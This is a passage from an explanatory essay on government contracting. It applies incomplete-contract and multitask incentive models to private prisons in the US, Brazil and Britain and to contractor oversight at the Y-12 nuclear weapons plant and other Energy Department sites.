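| Efficient | 2.25 | 4 | 6.0 | +6.5 | 6.3 |
| Private | 4 | 1 | 8.0 | +2.0 | 5.0 |
| Public | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.5 | +1.6 | 2.7 |

The private operator behaves identically in both cases, because b does not enter its calculation. It saves $8 million each time, at a cost in quality of $6 million in the first case and $2 million in the second. The two arrangements break even when b is about 2.5√e, at which point each dollar saved costs about 63 cents' worth of quality. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm rises at least in proportion to effort, which a square root does not, but the conditions still identify the best choices here.)

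### When each arrangement does better

Private provision is better if cutting costs does little harm to quality. It is also better if there is little room to cut costs and public employees have weak incentives, because the private operator's stronger incentive to make improvements then outweighs any harm from cutting costs. Public provision is better if the harm to quality nearly cancels the savings and either improvements matter little or public employees have almost as much reason as the private operator to pursue them.

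In this model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality may be higher or lower. A finding that private prisons are cheaper is therefore not evidence that they are better or worse value.

Hart and colleagues apply these conditions to other services. They favour private firms for rubbish collection, because careless work does little damage, and for weapons production, because the government can test a weapon against a written specification and innovation matters a great deal. They favour government control of foreign policy, because a government changes its mind as events unfold and a private operator could charge it for every change.

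The weapons example shows how a contract can change the answer. If the government can specify a particular harm and check for it, the operator has to avoid that harm or pay for it, and b no longer includes it.

In their basic model, Hart and colleagues assume that officials act in the public interest. When they relax this assumption, corruption leads to too much contracting, because a politician can extract a larger bribe for a valuable contract than for a warden's job. Patronage leads to too little contracting, because public payrolls let politicians reward their supporters.

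They judged that the harm from cost-cutting in prisons might be about as large as the savings, and that there was little scope for improvement. They concluded that the case against private operation was plausible in general and strongest for maximum-security prisons.

### What prison contracts leave open

Prison contracts are quite specific on most subjects. The American Correctional Association, which accredits prisons, had 463 standards for adult institutions when Hart and colleagues wrote, and governments could copy them into contracts. The food standards covered calories, the number of meals and the time between them. Many other standards required only a written policy, without specifying its content.

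The standard allowed force for self-defence, protecting others or property, and preventing escapes, "and then only as a last resort". A guard has to decide within seconds whether a situation meets that description, and the witnesses are mostly prisoners and colleagues. The standards also required officers to have 120 hours of training in their first year, but did little to regulate the quality of the training or the recruits.

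Private prisons cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, and nearly all of the saving came from lower wages. Public guards earned roughly 15 per cent more than private ones, and labour made up two-thirds of the cost.

ESMOR, the operator of a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, used this freedom. It won the contract partly by assuming lower wages than a rival bidder. The contract specified the types of worker to hire, but ESMOR met this requirement with people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract's training requirements, and the immigration service had done little about it, so gaps in the contract explain only part of the failure.

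### The federal comparison of 2016

Starting in 1997, the federal Bureau of Prisons hired companies to hold mostly low-security prisoners who were not US citizens. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) compared 14 of these contract prisons with 14 federally run prisons of similar size, location and security level, covering fiscal years 2011 to 2014.

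| | Contract prisons | Federal prisons |
|---|---|---|
| Assaults between prisoners, monthly per 10,000 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults on staff, monthly per 10,000 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Weapons found, monthly per 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Positive drug tests, monthly per 10,000 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Deaths, monthly per 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Full or partial lockdowns, four-year total | 101 | 11 |
| Mobile phones confiscated, four-year total | 4,849 | 400 |

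The contract prisons did worse on most measures of safety, but some of the figures are hard to interpret. Two prisons accounted for 82 per cent of the confiscated phones. One was beside a public road, from which people threw phones over the fence. At the other, Adams County in Mississippi, confiscations rose from 8 to 561 a year, and the prison attributed the increase to tighter security after a riot in 2012.

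The prisoners also differed in nationality. Foreign nationals made up about 96 per cent of those in contract prisons and an average of 12 per cent in the federal prisons chosen for comparison. The GEO Group, which ran several of the contract prisons, called the comparison apples-to-oranges. GEO had an obvious interest in saying so, but DOJ OIG also acknowledged that it could not isolate the effect of demographics. For the same reason, it warned against reading too much into the lower average annual cost of contract prisons, $22,488 per prisoner against $24,426.

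The averages therefore don't show whether private operation caused more violence. The inspector general's findings about individual prisons are better evidence about prison contracting, because they show what operators did when the contract or the monitoring didn't constrain them.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons wanted to reduce costs, so its contract for the Reeves County prison in Texas set no minimum staffing from January 2007 to March 2009. After prisoners rioted, the Bureau added a minimum number of guards. At the Adams County prison in Mississippi, prisoners killed an officer during a riot in 2012. The Justice Department's inspector general later audited that contract and found that in 19 of the 38 months after the riot, the company staffed fewer guard posts than it had at the time of the riot.

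The contracts also left a gap over where new prisoners slept. Two of the three prisons that DOJ OIG visited put new arrivals in segregation cells for about three weeks, even though the prisoners had broken no rules. The Bureau and the companies had read the contracts as counting segregation beds towards ordinary capacity, and a prison could not refuse anyone the Bureau sent. After the inspector general objected, the Bureau moved the prisoners out and amended the five contracts that needed it. Nobody had anticipated this problem, but it could be fixed with a contract clause once someone noticed it.

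Medical care was harder to monitor. The Bureau's on-site monitors filled in a monthly checklist of about 70 items, seven of them on health services. One of the seven covered whether staff had fingerprinted prisoners who died, but none covered whether prisoners received basic care. One prison went eight months without the full-time physician its approved staffing plan required, and the monitors still marked every health item as compliant. An annual review team that included medical staff then found 11 deficiencies, six of them repeated from the previous year.

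The low death rate in the table does not reveal this problem. Prisoners in contract prisons had at most 90 months left to serve, and the Bureau may have sent fewer old or sick people there. The Nation's *Obama's DOJ Says It One More Time* cites federal monitoring records of 34 deaths after poor care in private federal prisons between 2007 and mid-2015. A death is easy to verify, but someone with medical knowledge has to examine the case to tell whether better care would have prevented it.

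The Bureau did reduce harm when it could measure it and was prepared to end the contract. At D. Ray James, a GEO prison in Georgia, prisoners assaulted staff 114 times in fiscal year 2012. The Bureau issued a cure notice, the formal warning that precedes termination, and the company changed its personnel. Two years later the prison recorded one assault on staff.

### Private guards under a public warden

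In some Brazilian prisons, the government kept control inside the building by appointing the warden. It also built the prison and guarded the perimeter, while a company supplied the internal guards, food, medical care and legal help for a fixed fee. *Private Operation with Public Supervision*, by Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, compared six such prisons in the state of Paraná with seven fully public ones between 2001 and 2006.

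The contracts set no standards for quality, so the Hart model would predict low costs and poor service. The private prisons did cost less, at 1,266 reais per prisoner per month in 2004, compared with 1,387 in the public prisons. But they averaged 0.48 deaths a year, compared with 1.47 in the public prisons. In prisons for convicted people, inmates had 5.9 medical appointments a year in the private prisons and 3.4 in the public ones. The amount of legal help was about the same.

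The private prisons had easier conditions. They held an average of 387 people, against 646 in the public prisons, were on average 25 years newer, and had more prisoners whom psychologists rated as easy to manage. Adjusting only for size narrows the gap in deaths to roughly 1.2 a year per 1,000 prisoners in the private prisons against 2.3 in the public ones. Cabral and colleagues controlled for these differences statistically and still found fewer deaths in the private prisons, though the result was only marginally significant.

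The study's result on escapes depends on excluding a mass escape from a private prison, organised by an outside gang. Judging by the study's averages, 16 people got out. Without that event, private prisons averaged 0.08 escapes a year and public ones 0.90. Including it raises the private average to 0.67, and the difference is no longer statistically clear. Excluding an outlier is reasonable in a study of routine performance, but a mass escape is the kind of failure a government most wants a prison to prevent.

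The study also compared two prisons in the state of Bahia with the same design and 268 places each. Over two years, the public prison recorded 35 assaults between prisoners and eight escapes, while the privately operated one recorded three assaults and no escapes. The private prison did have a riot, and the company paid for the damage. The private prison employed fewer people and paid its guards 684 reais a month in 2004, compared with 1,176 in the public prison.

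Cabral and colleagues present these results as evidence against the prediction that private operation lowers quality. But the results also fit the mechanism behind that prediction. The company in Brazil could not freely introduce a saving that harmed prisoners, because a public warden worked in the building and could refuse to approve its invoices, which left much of the residual control with the state. Cabral and Saussier (2013), who compared prison contracts in Brazil, France and the United States, also stress the importance of who holds the decision rights, as well as who owns the prison.

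Two American studies better account for differences between prisoners. Patrick Bayer and David Pozen (2005) examined juvenile facilities in Florida. For-profit operators cost less, but the young people they released reoffended more often, and the cost of confining them again exceeded the saving over non-profit operators. Anita Mukherjee (2021) used changes in the number of private beds in Mississippi, which affected who went to a private prison for reasons unrelated to the prisoner. People in private prisons served about 90 days longer and received more conduct violations, with no apparent change in reoffending. The state paid for each occupied bed, and the extra days offset about half of the savings from contracting. Prison staff decide when to report misconduct, and that discretion is hard to control by contract.

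### Taking back control: HMP Birmingham

A step-in right lets the government temporarily take over a contracted service without first ending the contract. In the model's terms, the government regains residual control if quality falls too far. The British government used this right at HMP Birmingham, a prison that the security company G4S had run since 2011.

Hundreds of prisoners rioted there in December 2016. When Peter Clarke, the chief inspector of prisons, visited in summer 2018, his team found prisoners using drugs openly and some staff asleep or locked in their offices. He invoked a procedure that requires ministers to respond publicly to urgent problems. On 20 August the Ministry of Justice announced that it was taking over the prison. It brought in a governor and 30 extra officers from the public service and cut the number of prisoners by about 300.

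The ministry had planned to run the prison for six months, but it extended the takeover and then ended the contract seven years early. G4S agreed to pay £9.9 million towards the extra costs, and the prison returned permanently to the public sector in July 2019.

The takeover worked quickly because the government ran most of the country's prisons itself and could send experienced staff. This made replacing the operator much easier than it would have been for a function such as the root zone. But the government took 20 months after the riot to decide to act. The ministry already had its own monitors inside the prison, and Clarke criticised them along with G4S. The takeover came only after an inspectorate independent of both the ministry and G4S had reported.

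The failure may have had causes other than private operation. In 2018 Clarke used the same urgent procedure for three other prisons, all state-run: Nottingham, Exeter and Bedford.

### US federal policy since 2016

A week after the inspector general's report, Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told the Bureau of Prisons to phase out private prisons. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew her memorandum in February 2017, as Reason Foundation's *Examining the Inspector General’s Report on Private Prisons* recounts. In January 2021, President Biden ordered the Justice Department not to renew its contracts with private prisons, and the Bureau's last one ended in November 2022. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the Bureau may sign such contracts again but does not have to.

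Biden's order never covered immigration detention, which is run by a different department that holds most of its detainees in privately run facilities. Congress provided $45 billion for immigration detention in July 2025. Federal demand for private operators has therefore grown, mainly outside the prison system that the inspector general examined.

### Whether better contracts would solve the problem

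Volokh, a legal scholar, thinks the comparative studies give reason to be cautiously pleased with private prisons. Defenders of contracting can add that many of the failures above had simple remedies. The Bureau could have required enough guards at Reeves from the start, and its monitors could have checked whether a doctor's position was filled.

This objection is largely right about those cases. Where the physician was missing, the approved staffing plan required one, so the failure was in monitoring, not in the contract. Critics who blame every bad private prison on incomplete contracts overstate what the model explains.

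But these remedies concern things that an official can count, such as guards, beds and appointments. A prison can employ the required doctor and still give poor care. Cameras could make the use of force easier to judge afterwards if the operator keeps the recordings. When DOJ OIG visited three prisons, the faults it found included improper storage of such footage. Some governments pay for outcomes instead. The Australian state of Victoria offers the operator of Ravenhall prison a bonus if fewer released prisoners return. But reoffending also depends on jobs, housing and policing, so it is a noisy measure of the operator's work.

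### Reputation and rebidding

An operator that hopes to keep its contract may protect quality even where the contract is silent. Cabral and colleagues' model of the Brazilian system gives a condition for this. Suppose an operator can save C each month by letting quality fall, and each month there is a probability μ that the government finds out and ends the contract. The operator values a dollar next month at δ dollars now. It will maintain quality only if its monthly profit from honest work is at least

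C(1 − δ)/(δμ).

If C is $100,000, δ is 0.99 and μ is 5 per cent, a profit of about $20,000 a month is enough. If μ, the chance of discovery, falls to 1 per cent, the operator needs about $101,000 a month. Reputation therefore protects quality best where outsiders can see failures, and least against the hidden harms that the contract also fails to cover.

Rebidding has a further drawback, because competition between bidders lowers the price and with it the profit that a dishonest operator stands to lose. Hart and colleagues also point out that a government can replace a poor public manager as well as a poor contractor, so this possibility does not by itself favour private operation. In the federal system, three companies ran all 14 contract prisons, which limited the Bureau's choice of replacements.

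The same condition helps explain why a public warden can be useful. To let quality fall, the company would have to bribe him with part of its saving. If he would get half, the job has to be worth only half as much to him, above his next best option, as the contract would have to be worth to the company above its own, assuming he is as likely to lose his job as the company is to lose its contract. Brazilian wardens earned about 40 per cent above their regular pay, and the press and human rights groups watched prisons closely.

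### The dispute over incomplete contracts

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory at a more basic level in "Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts" (1999). They argued that a contract can be just as effective when the parties cannot describe future events. If the parties can foresee how much they might gain or lose, they can agree in advance on a procedure that gets them to reveal the facts later.

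Suppose the government and a prison operator both know whether a cost saving has harmed quality by $1 million or $5 million, but a court could not tell which. The contract requires the operator to pay whatever harm the government declares, so the government is tempted to declare $5 million every time. To prevent this, the contract lets the operator challenge the declaration. If it does, the government pays a $10 million fine and must choose whether to have the lost quality restored for $3 million.

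If the true harm is $1 million, the government declines, and the operator receives the fine. If the true harm is $5 million, the government accepts, and the operator must pay a $10 million fine of its own to an outsider. The operator therefore challenges only false declarations, and the government, expecting this, declares the true harm. The operator pays for b and chooses the efficient level of savings, whoever owns the prison. John Moore and Rafael Repullo developed procedures of this kind in 1988.

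Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in "Foundations of Incomplete Contracts" (1999) that the parties may not be able to commit to such a procedure. Once a fine is due to an outsider, both parties would gain by cancelling it and sharing the money, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters them. Hart and Moore showed that when parties can always renegotiate and the service is complex enough, an elaborate contract may achieve no more than a simple one. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2012) also found that even slight doubt about what the other side knows can destroy the incentive to tell the truth.

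The theoretical dispute remains open because each result depends on what the parties can commit to and what they know. The more serious problem for prisons is that Maskin and Tirole, like Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, assume the government can see the harm even if it cannot prove it. At the prison without a full-time physician, the Bureau's monthly checklists recorded full compliance on health services, so officials relying on them would have truthfully declared zero harm.

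## The Y-12 nuclear weapons plant: good ratings before a security failure

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. The government owns the plant and pays a company to run it. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences at night and reached the wall of the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. Less than a year earlier, federal officials had rated the company's management of security "Excellent". Unlike the prison monitors, who used a short health checklist, these officials had carried out hundreds of assessments. They could also withhold millions of dollars of the company's award fee.

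### How companies run the weapons plants

Management and operating (M&O) contracts date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Under these contracts, the government owns the land, buildings and nuclear material, while a company hires the workforce and manages daily operations. The Department of Energy (DOE) reimburses the company's costs and pays it a fee. The department uses such contracts for 90 per cent of its mission, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, noted in 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, relies on M&O contracts at eight sites.

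When one of these contracts changes hands, the new company replaces the senior managers but keeps most of the workforce. Switching operators therefore costs much less than it would if the company owned the plant, but it also changes less at the plant.

Each year NNSA issues a performance evaluation plan setting out how it will judge the operator. Y-12's operator, B&W Y-12, received the *Fiscal Year 2012 Performance Evaluation Plan* (2011) three days before the fiscal year began. Part of the company's fee depended on specific results, such as delivering a product on schedule, and part on goals that several sites shared. The rest, called the award fee, depended on officials' judgement of its performance in weapons work and other programmes, operations, and business management. Security was one of many subjects under operations, along with radiation protection, maintenance and waste.

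The operator also has to assess its own work through what the department calls a contractor assurance system. According to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026), it must pay most attention to activities that could do serious harm, log the faults it finds, grade them by significance, correct them and promptly tell the contracting officer about problems. It must also compare its performance with that of other companies and test whether the assurance system works. Federal officials at the site use the results to decide where to look more closely. A good record earns lighter oversight, which saves effort on both sides but gives the operator a reason to grade its faults as minor.

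### The night of 28 July 2012

The activists, Greg Boertje-Obed, Megan Rice and Michael Walli, set off alarms as they cut through the fences around the uranium building. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes many failures, beginning with the guards' response. An officer inside the building checked the alarm with a camera that could swivel and zoom. The rules did not allow this, because an intruder can see where such a camera is pointing and avoid it. The camera showed the activists, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.

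The activists then beat on the wall with a hammer, and guards mistook the noise for maintenance work. The first officer to drive up was briefly on the phone and noticed them only when they approached him to surrender. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. The department required work on critical security equipment to begin within 24 hours of a failure, but B&W had put cameras in a lower category whose repairs could wait. A senior B&W official said that even critical repairs were due within five to ten days, and later conceded that this was only a goal. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas run by a sister company, classed its cameras as critical.

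Another device had a feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the security zone. The feature wasn't working, and nobody knew for how long, because the periodic test checked only whether the device was sending a signal, not whether the feature worked.

When equipment failed, the plant relied on what it called compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look. These could continue indefinitely, and they depended on alert guards. A senior NNSA official thought that overuse of these measures, together with false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. NNSA had also told the site in December 2011 to plan for a smaller security budget, and the guard company had responded by ending nightly patrols inside buildings and reducing roving patrols.

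B&W maintained the plant's security fences, sensors and cameras, while WSI-Oak Ridge supplied and trained the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. WSI raised many concerns about a new alarm system that B&W was installing and recommended delaying parts of it. A joint working group judged several of the problems significant for security, but B&W's project manager classed many of them as enhancements to make later. Guards started their shifts without being told which equipment was broken. Neither company was responsible for the whole sequence from alarm to response, so only NNSA could have made sure the parts worked together.

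### What officials knew before the intrusion

For the year that ended in September 2011, NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* rated security management "Excellent" and physical security "Good". After 220 assessments of security management and 96 of physical security, the local federal office concluded that both programmes were working at a high level. The evaluators did record repeated problems with locks and keys, and they criticised the company's self-assessment for a "lack of introspection" about them. They also credited the company with $8.39 million in savings and avoided costs from carrying out new NNSA policies.

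According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the local office's quarterly security reports had been positive since at least 2010. Senior officials said the office based those reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA then based its high ratings on the quarterly reports. NNSA pointed out that another DOE office had reviewed the site in May 2012 and found a high probability of detecting intruders. That review covered only the alarm system, which did detect the intruders in July.

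A second check adds much more protection if it is independent of the first. Suppose an operator's self-assessment misses one serious fault in five, and a federal inspection also misses one in five. If their errors are independent, both will miss a given fault 4 per cent of the time, but the figure stays at 20 per cent if the federal official only summarises the self-assessment.

Federal officials and B&W both received a daily list of faulty security equipment, but neither analysed how the faults together affected the protection of any one area. Asked why they had let the backlog of repairs grow, the officials told the inspector general that they "could no longer intervene" under the contractor assurance system. They believed they could not press for a repair as long as B&W had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. One official also described an instruction to look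 at whether B&W accomplished the mission, not how.

The government owned every fence and camera at Y-12, so it formally had far more residual control than a government that sends prisoners to a company's own prison, but its officials had stopped using that control. The M&O contract did not force them to stop. Pantex operated under the same agency and the same kind of contract, and compensatory measures there needed federal approval.

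### The compromised security test

A month after the intrusion, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' skills and knowledge. On the night of 29 August, one inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in the patrol vehicle of the WSI official who was escorting him. Many other guards and supervisors had already received it, with the answers.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how this happened. The inspectors had sent the draft test to the local federal office and to B&W so that someone who knew the site could check it. The federal security official did not think commenting was his role. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at WSI, who passed it to two of his officers. One of them sent it to the shift captains as a study aid, and from there it reached the guards the inspectors meant to test.

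WSI's staff all denied intending to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence to the contrary but doubted them, partly because the document was clearly labelled as a test. The officer who circulated it had also written that guards should not have it "in hand during an audit". WSI's written defence later included a copy of his email without those words. He said he had drafted that version, decided against it and then printed it by mistake. WSI dismissed him, and the inspector general could not establish whether his account was true.

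NNSA blamed the leak on a contractor official who had abused a position of trust. The inspector general thought the more basic cause was the government's lack of expertise. Federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to check the test questions, so the inspectors turned to the contractor. This allowed one of the contractor's senior security officials to comment on a test of the contractor's own performance. The inspector general's account explains why the companies had the test in the first place, though NNSA's fits what they did with it.

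Inspectors had found similar problems at Oak Ridge before. In 2004 the inspector general reported that two guards had seen computer simulations of the scenarios in a performance test before taking it. He also heard accounts of improper conduct in such tests going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 he found that guards spent about 40 per cent less time on combat refresher training than their training plan specified, while the official records listed the planned hours as the actual hours.

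### What the companies lost

NNSA temporarily suspended nuclear operations and gave B&W 30 days to show why it should keep its contract (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). NNSA also put the guards under B&W's control, and B&W ended WSI's contract that autumn.

Huotari (2013) reported in *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* that B&W earned $35.9 million of the $60.9 million in fee available for the year. The $12.2 million included all of the fee tied to security and a $10 million general management deduction, according to Huotari. That implies a security fee of only about $2.2 million, less than 4 per cent of the total available. Most of the penalty came from the general management deduction, which NNSA made at its discretion after the breach.

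B&W also lost fee for other reasons. It was designing a new uranium processing building and had reported more than 75 per cent of the engineering design as complete when it told NNSA that the equipment would not fit inside. B&W estimated that the problem would add $539 million and 13 months to the project.

In its evaluation for 2012, NNSA lowered both security ratings to "Unsatisfactory". It also found that B&W had loosened the testing requirements for security equipment before the breach. The evaluators wrote that the breach alone would have cost B&W its entire fee for operations. They still rated operations as a whole "satisfactory", because B&W had made rapid repairs in the last two months of the year and done acceptable work in other areas.

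In January 2013 NNSA chose another company, Consolidated Nuclear Security, to run both Y-12 and Pantex. Officials gave the breach "due consideration" in choosing the company, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Security breach given due consideration in Y-12, Pantex award* (2013). But NNSA had started the competition before the breach, so B&W might have lost the plant anyway. B&W stayed until July 2014 because losing bidders protested the award. Bechtel, a part-owner of B&W Y-12, was also a leading member of the winning team. In 2024, after NNSA separated the two sites again, a team led by B&W's successor company won the contract for Pantex. Few companies can run a nuclear weapons plant, so one that loses a contract has a fair chance of returning.

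Changing the operator did not quickly fix the equipment either. A later inspector general's report found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without meeting NNSA's requirement for a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security systems, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

### How a bonus for one task weakens another

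The linear pay model assumed an agent with one task. Holmström and Milgrom extended it to several in "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991). Suppose an operator divides its effort between finishing new projects, e₁, and keeping existing equipment in repair, e₂. Its cost of effort is

(e₁² + e₂²)/2 + e₁e₂/2.

Because of the last term, more work on one task makes the other more costly, as happens when both need the same technicians. The operator cares about each task with a weight of 1, perhaps from professional pride. The government can measure only the projects, and pays a bonus of b for each unit of e₁. The operator therefore maximises

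(1 + b)e₁ + e₂ − (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − e₁e₂/2.

It increases each effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, so

e₁ + e₂/2 = 1 + b and e₂ + e₁/2 = 1.

For b between 0 and 1, the solution is

e₁ = (2 + 4b)/3 and e₂ = (2 − 2b)/3.

| Bonus b | Projects e₁ | Repairs e₂ | Total effort | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
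| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

As the bonus rises from 0 to 1, measured performance triples and total effort grows by half. An official who saw only the project reports would conclude that the bonus was working. If the public benefit were the sum of the two efforts, the official would be right that output had risen.

Security does not add up in this way, because an intruder needs only one gap. A new alarm is little use if the camera that shows what set it off is broken. If the weaker of the two efforts determines how safe the plant is, safety falls from 0.67 to 0.33 and then to 0, so the best bonus for projects alone is zero. Holmström and Milgrom used this logic to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure part of their work.

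An average rating, like the total in the table, can hide a failure in one area behind good work in another. NNSA could rate operations satisfactory in 2012 because good work on waste offset the security failure. Averaging may be a reasonable way to set a company's pay, but the result is a poor guide to whether the uranium is secure.

The damage in the example comes from the term e₁e₂/2. If each task had its own technicians, that term would disappear and e₂ would stay at 1 whatever the bonus. Measuring repairs would also help, because officials could then pay a bonus of 0.5 on each task, and both efforts would be 1.

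Maintenance at Y-12 closely resembled the example. The same workers repaired old security equipment and installed the new system, and B&W added no staff for the $85 million installation project. Contractor officials told the inspector general that the repair backlog had grown because managers diverted workers to the installation. In its 2011 evaluation, NNSA praised the project for making up lost time and being on track to finish on schedule and within budget. A year later, NNSA found that the system B&W had installed didn't meet requirements.

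This doesn't prove that the fee caused the backlog. Tight maintenance budgets would also have produced a backlog, and the technicians presumably did not receive the bonus. But NNSA did reward visible savings and progress in its evaluations. In 2012 B&W counted 389 productivity initiatives worth about $63.6 million. NNSA checked 19 of them, worth $28 million, and praised the programme in the same document that described the complete failure of the security system.

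Holmström and Milgrom also advised giving easily measured tasks to one agent and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that the principal can use strong incentives for the first without harming the second. NNSA had instead put security equipment in one contract and guards in another. Neither company could provide much protection if the other did its part badly, and each could blame the other when something went wrong.

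### Penalties that exceed what the operator can pay

NNSA could attach a very large penalty to any serious failure, whatever its cause, but a contractor cannot pay more than it owns. As Steven Shavell explained in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), a party therefore treats any harm larger than its assets as if it were equal to them.

Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But an operator with assets of $100 million can lose at most that amount, so the safeguard saves it only $100,000 a year on average. It will not buy the safeguard unless it has at least $3 billion to lose. Raising the penalty from $1 billion to $10 billion would not change its decision.

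The company that signs an M&O contract is often newly formed for that purpose and has few assets. The department usually requires the company's parents to guarantee its performance, which puts more assets at stake. Shavell considered compulsory insurance and direct safety regulation as other remedies. Insurance works best if the insurer can observe how careful the operator is and adjust the premium, but an insurer would find it no easier to judge this at Y-12 than NNSA did.

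The operator bears almost none of the cost of a nuclear accident, because the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and pays the public's claims against them. In 2005 Congress set the limit on the indemnity at $10 billion, to rise with inflation, and in 2024 it extended the scheme for 40 years. Without an indemnity, companies with substantial assets might refuse the work, which would leave the government with companies that had little to lose and the public with a less reliable source of compensation.

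Congress partly made up for this in 1988 by letting the department fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The fines apply to each violation for each day it continues, but a non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed its fee for a year. The department can also fine contractors for violations involving classified information. Neither power was designed for a broken camera on a fence, and even a large fine would be tiny compared with the harm from stolen weapons material.

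Cost reimbursement makes the problem less severe than in Shavell's model. Because the government pays for approved safeguards, an M&O contractor has less reason to leave them out than a company on a fixed price. The contractor still decides how much management attention to give them and how frankly to report their faults. In those decisions, its main financial stakes are its fee, the chance of keeping the contract and its prospects of winning others. If carelessness raised the annual chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000, and a disaster would forfeit the full year's fee of $60.9 million, B&W's expected loss of fee would be only about $61,000 a year. The government can strengthen the incentive considerably by checking for careless work before a disaster, because it will find broken cameras far more often than it will suffer thefts.

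### Federal oversight since 2024

GAO's August 2026 report examines the same kind of self-checking at companies that clean up old nuclear sites for a different branch of the department. Federal offices at Hanford, in Washington state, and at the Idaho site both declared their contractors' assurance systems effective without having defined "effective" or stated any criteria. At Hanford, the contractor had found in its own review that it improperly closed or poorly documented 13 of 33 sampled problems from its two most serious categories. In Idaho, 15 incidents over eight months put workers at risk of excess radiation before the contractor identified the trend.

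The third office, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, did not reach a conclusion about whether the contractor's assurance system was effective. In 2023 its fee assessment counted the contractor's improved participation in the system as a strength. That year, a review commissioned by the contractor found that staff were reluctant to log problems and that managers pressed them to grade problems as minor. GAO found no evidence that any of the three offices reduced a contractor's fee between 2022 and 2024 because of a weak assurance system.

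GAO did not choose the three sites at random, so these cases could be unrepresentative. But GAO also cites a 2024 assessment by the department's independent oversight office, which drew on about 4,000 problems at nine sites and found that contractors had handled a quarter of them inadequately. Four contractors had recorded hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as suggestions or optional improvements, and so did little or nothing about them.

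Cleanup officials in Washington were in a poor position to notice. They tracked 64 problems across all their sites in 2024 and 2025, while one Hanford contractor identified 2,734 in fiscal year 2024 alone. They had not done their planned assessments of the local federal offices since 2020, and they spent time helping those offices cope with shortages of staff and expertise. Because of these shortages, the Washington officials expect to rely more on the contractors' own systems.

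The recent evidence on the weapons sites is less direct. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reports that most of NNSA's operators received high ratings for that year. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026), citing another GAO study, reports that cost overruns on the agency's major construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and their combined delays from 9 years to 30. The high ratings are compatible with these overruns and delays because construction is only part of the operators' work, and GAO attributed some of the increase to suppliers and input prices. Operators can also earn less when they miss targets. The operator of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina earned only about $13 million of a possible $32 million for meeting specific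 goals.

Some outside checks are becoming less common. A memorandum from the Secretary of Energy, which GAO examined in 2026, limits independent reviews of construction projects expected to cost between $300 million and $1 billion. NNSA has also been changing how it manages contractors since a 2022 internal report. In 2025, GAO recommended that NNSA monitor whether these reforms increase the risk of fraud, waste and abuse, and NNSA agreed.

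### The case for letting operators check themselves

The department has good reasons to want operators to check their own work. The cleanup programme's contractors employ more than 25,000 people, who handle the equipment every day and see faults that a visiting official would miss. Managers who leave safety to federal inspectors may also come to treat it as a matter of passing inspections.

GAO's report contains evidence for this view as well as against it. Hanford's contractor itself discovered that it was closing problems improperly. The contractor at Los Alamos found a widespread breakdown in its own training programme, which led to an order to stop work. At Y-12, by contrast, the local federal office made 316 assessments of security management and physical security in one year without recognising how weak the system was. More federal inspections of the same kind might not have prevented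 the breach.

Self-checking also suits some plants better than others. NNSA first tried lighter oversight at its Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. A customer can test those parts after delivery, so careless work will eventually show up as defects. Carelessness in a guard force is harder to detect because years can pass without an intruder.

The evidence supports letting operators find their own faults more strongly than letting them decide how serious those faults are. Workers are well placed to notice a broken camera, but their managers have an incentive to call it minor, because a more serious grade means more analysis, more federal attention and sometimes lost fee. Penalising an operator for the number of faults it reports would make this worse. Officials can instead let the operator search for faults, then examine a sample to see whether it graded and fixed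 them properly. They can also require their approval for any long-term substitute for broken equipment, and run tests that the operator has not seen in advance.

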